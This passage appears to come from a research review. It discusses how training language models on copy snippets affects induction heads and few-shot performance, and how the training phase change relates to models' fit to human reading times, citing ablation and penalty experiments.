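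In the two smaller model sizes, the snippets made the strongest induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number. But at 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had 12 heads with positive induction scores, compared with 6 in the best model trained with snippets. The paper's claim that snippets reliably increase induction activity is therefore too strong.

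The snippets did not improve few-shot performance. Average scores on 14 standard benchmarks differed by about one point or less at every model size. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on natural text scored 20.0%, while the three trained with snippets scored between 14.7% and 15.2%. Their loss on natural text was also about 0.06 nats higher. The reversed snippets did about as much harm as the forward ones, so the likely cause is that the models trained on less natural text.

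Sabry and Belz also removed the highest-scoring 2% of induction heads in each layer, with a minimum of one per layer. In the 1-billion-parameter models, this lowered the score on the simple tasks by 19.5% for the model trained on natural text and by 8.7–14.5% for the others. They conclude that models trained on natural text depend more on their induction heads, and that training on snippets produces redundant ones.

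This conclusion is less secure at the smaller sizes. In the smallest natural-text model, removing random heads raised the score by 17%, so the noise is nearly as large as the effect. At 0.5 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered the natural-text model's score by 10.4 percentage points more than removing random heads did. In the model trained with forward snippets, the difference was 14.1 points. The results still show that stronger induction scores do not guarantee better in-context learning, but copying random tokens is a very narrow training task. Training on text with richer repeated structure might have a different effect.

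### The fit to human reading

The phase change also coincides with a change in how well language models predict human reading times. People tend to read a word more slowly when it is less predictable, so researchers measure how much a model's probabilities improve a statistical prediction of reading times. This improvement grows early in training and then often shrinks, even though the model's loss keeps falling. Earlier work had placed the turning point at about 2 billion tokens.

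Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that the point in training where models best fit human reading data moves with the phase change. They compared Pythia models with small GPT-2-style models trained with different batch sizes. The phase change came at very different times in these models. In three of four collections of reading data, the fit peaked at about the same time as the phase change. The exception was MECO, an eye-tracking collection with known errors.

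One paper defines the phase change by the formation of induction heads and of heads that attend from a word to the word it depends on grammatically. Both kinds form early, which makes it hard to say which is connected to the decline. One-layer models can't form induction heads but also began to decline, so induction heads cannot be the whole explanation. A model with no attention layers did not begin to decline.

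Removing single heads from trained models was also inconclusive. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, removing heads with high prefix-matching scores tended to improve the fit to one collection, with a correlation of 0.7. But this was one of 200 comparisons, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Aoyama and Wilcox then trained two-layer models with a penalty on either grammatical attention or copying. Penalizing grammatical attention generally gave the models a better fit at the end of training. Penalizing copying had mixed results and worsened the fit to MECO at both penalty strengths. They conclude that the phase change alters what the model learns afterwards, rather than creating particular heads that spoil the fit.

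The evidence that grammatical attention contributes to the decline in fit to reading times is stronger than the evidence that induction does. Aoyama and Wilcox penalized copying on synthetic repeated sequences, an approach that left copying in natural text intact when Şahin's team tried it. The penalty did lower the in-context learning score, so it probably had some effect on ordinary text, but the models may still have learned to copy in another way. Measuring how well the HAPAX model fits reading times would be a better test of whether copying contributes to the decline.
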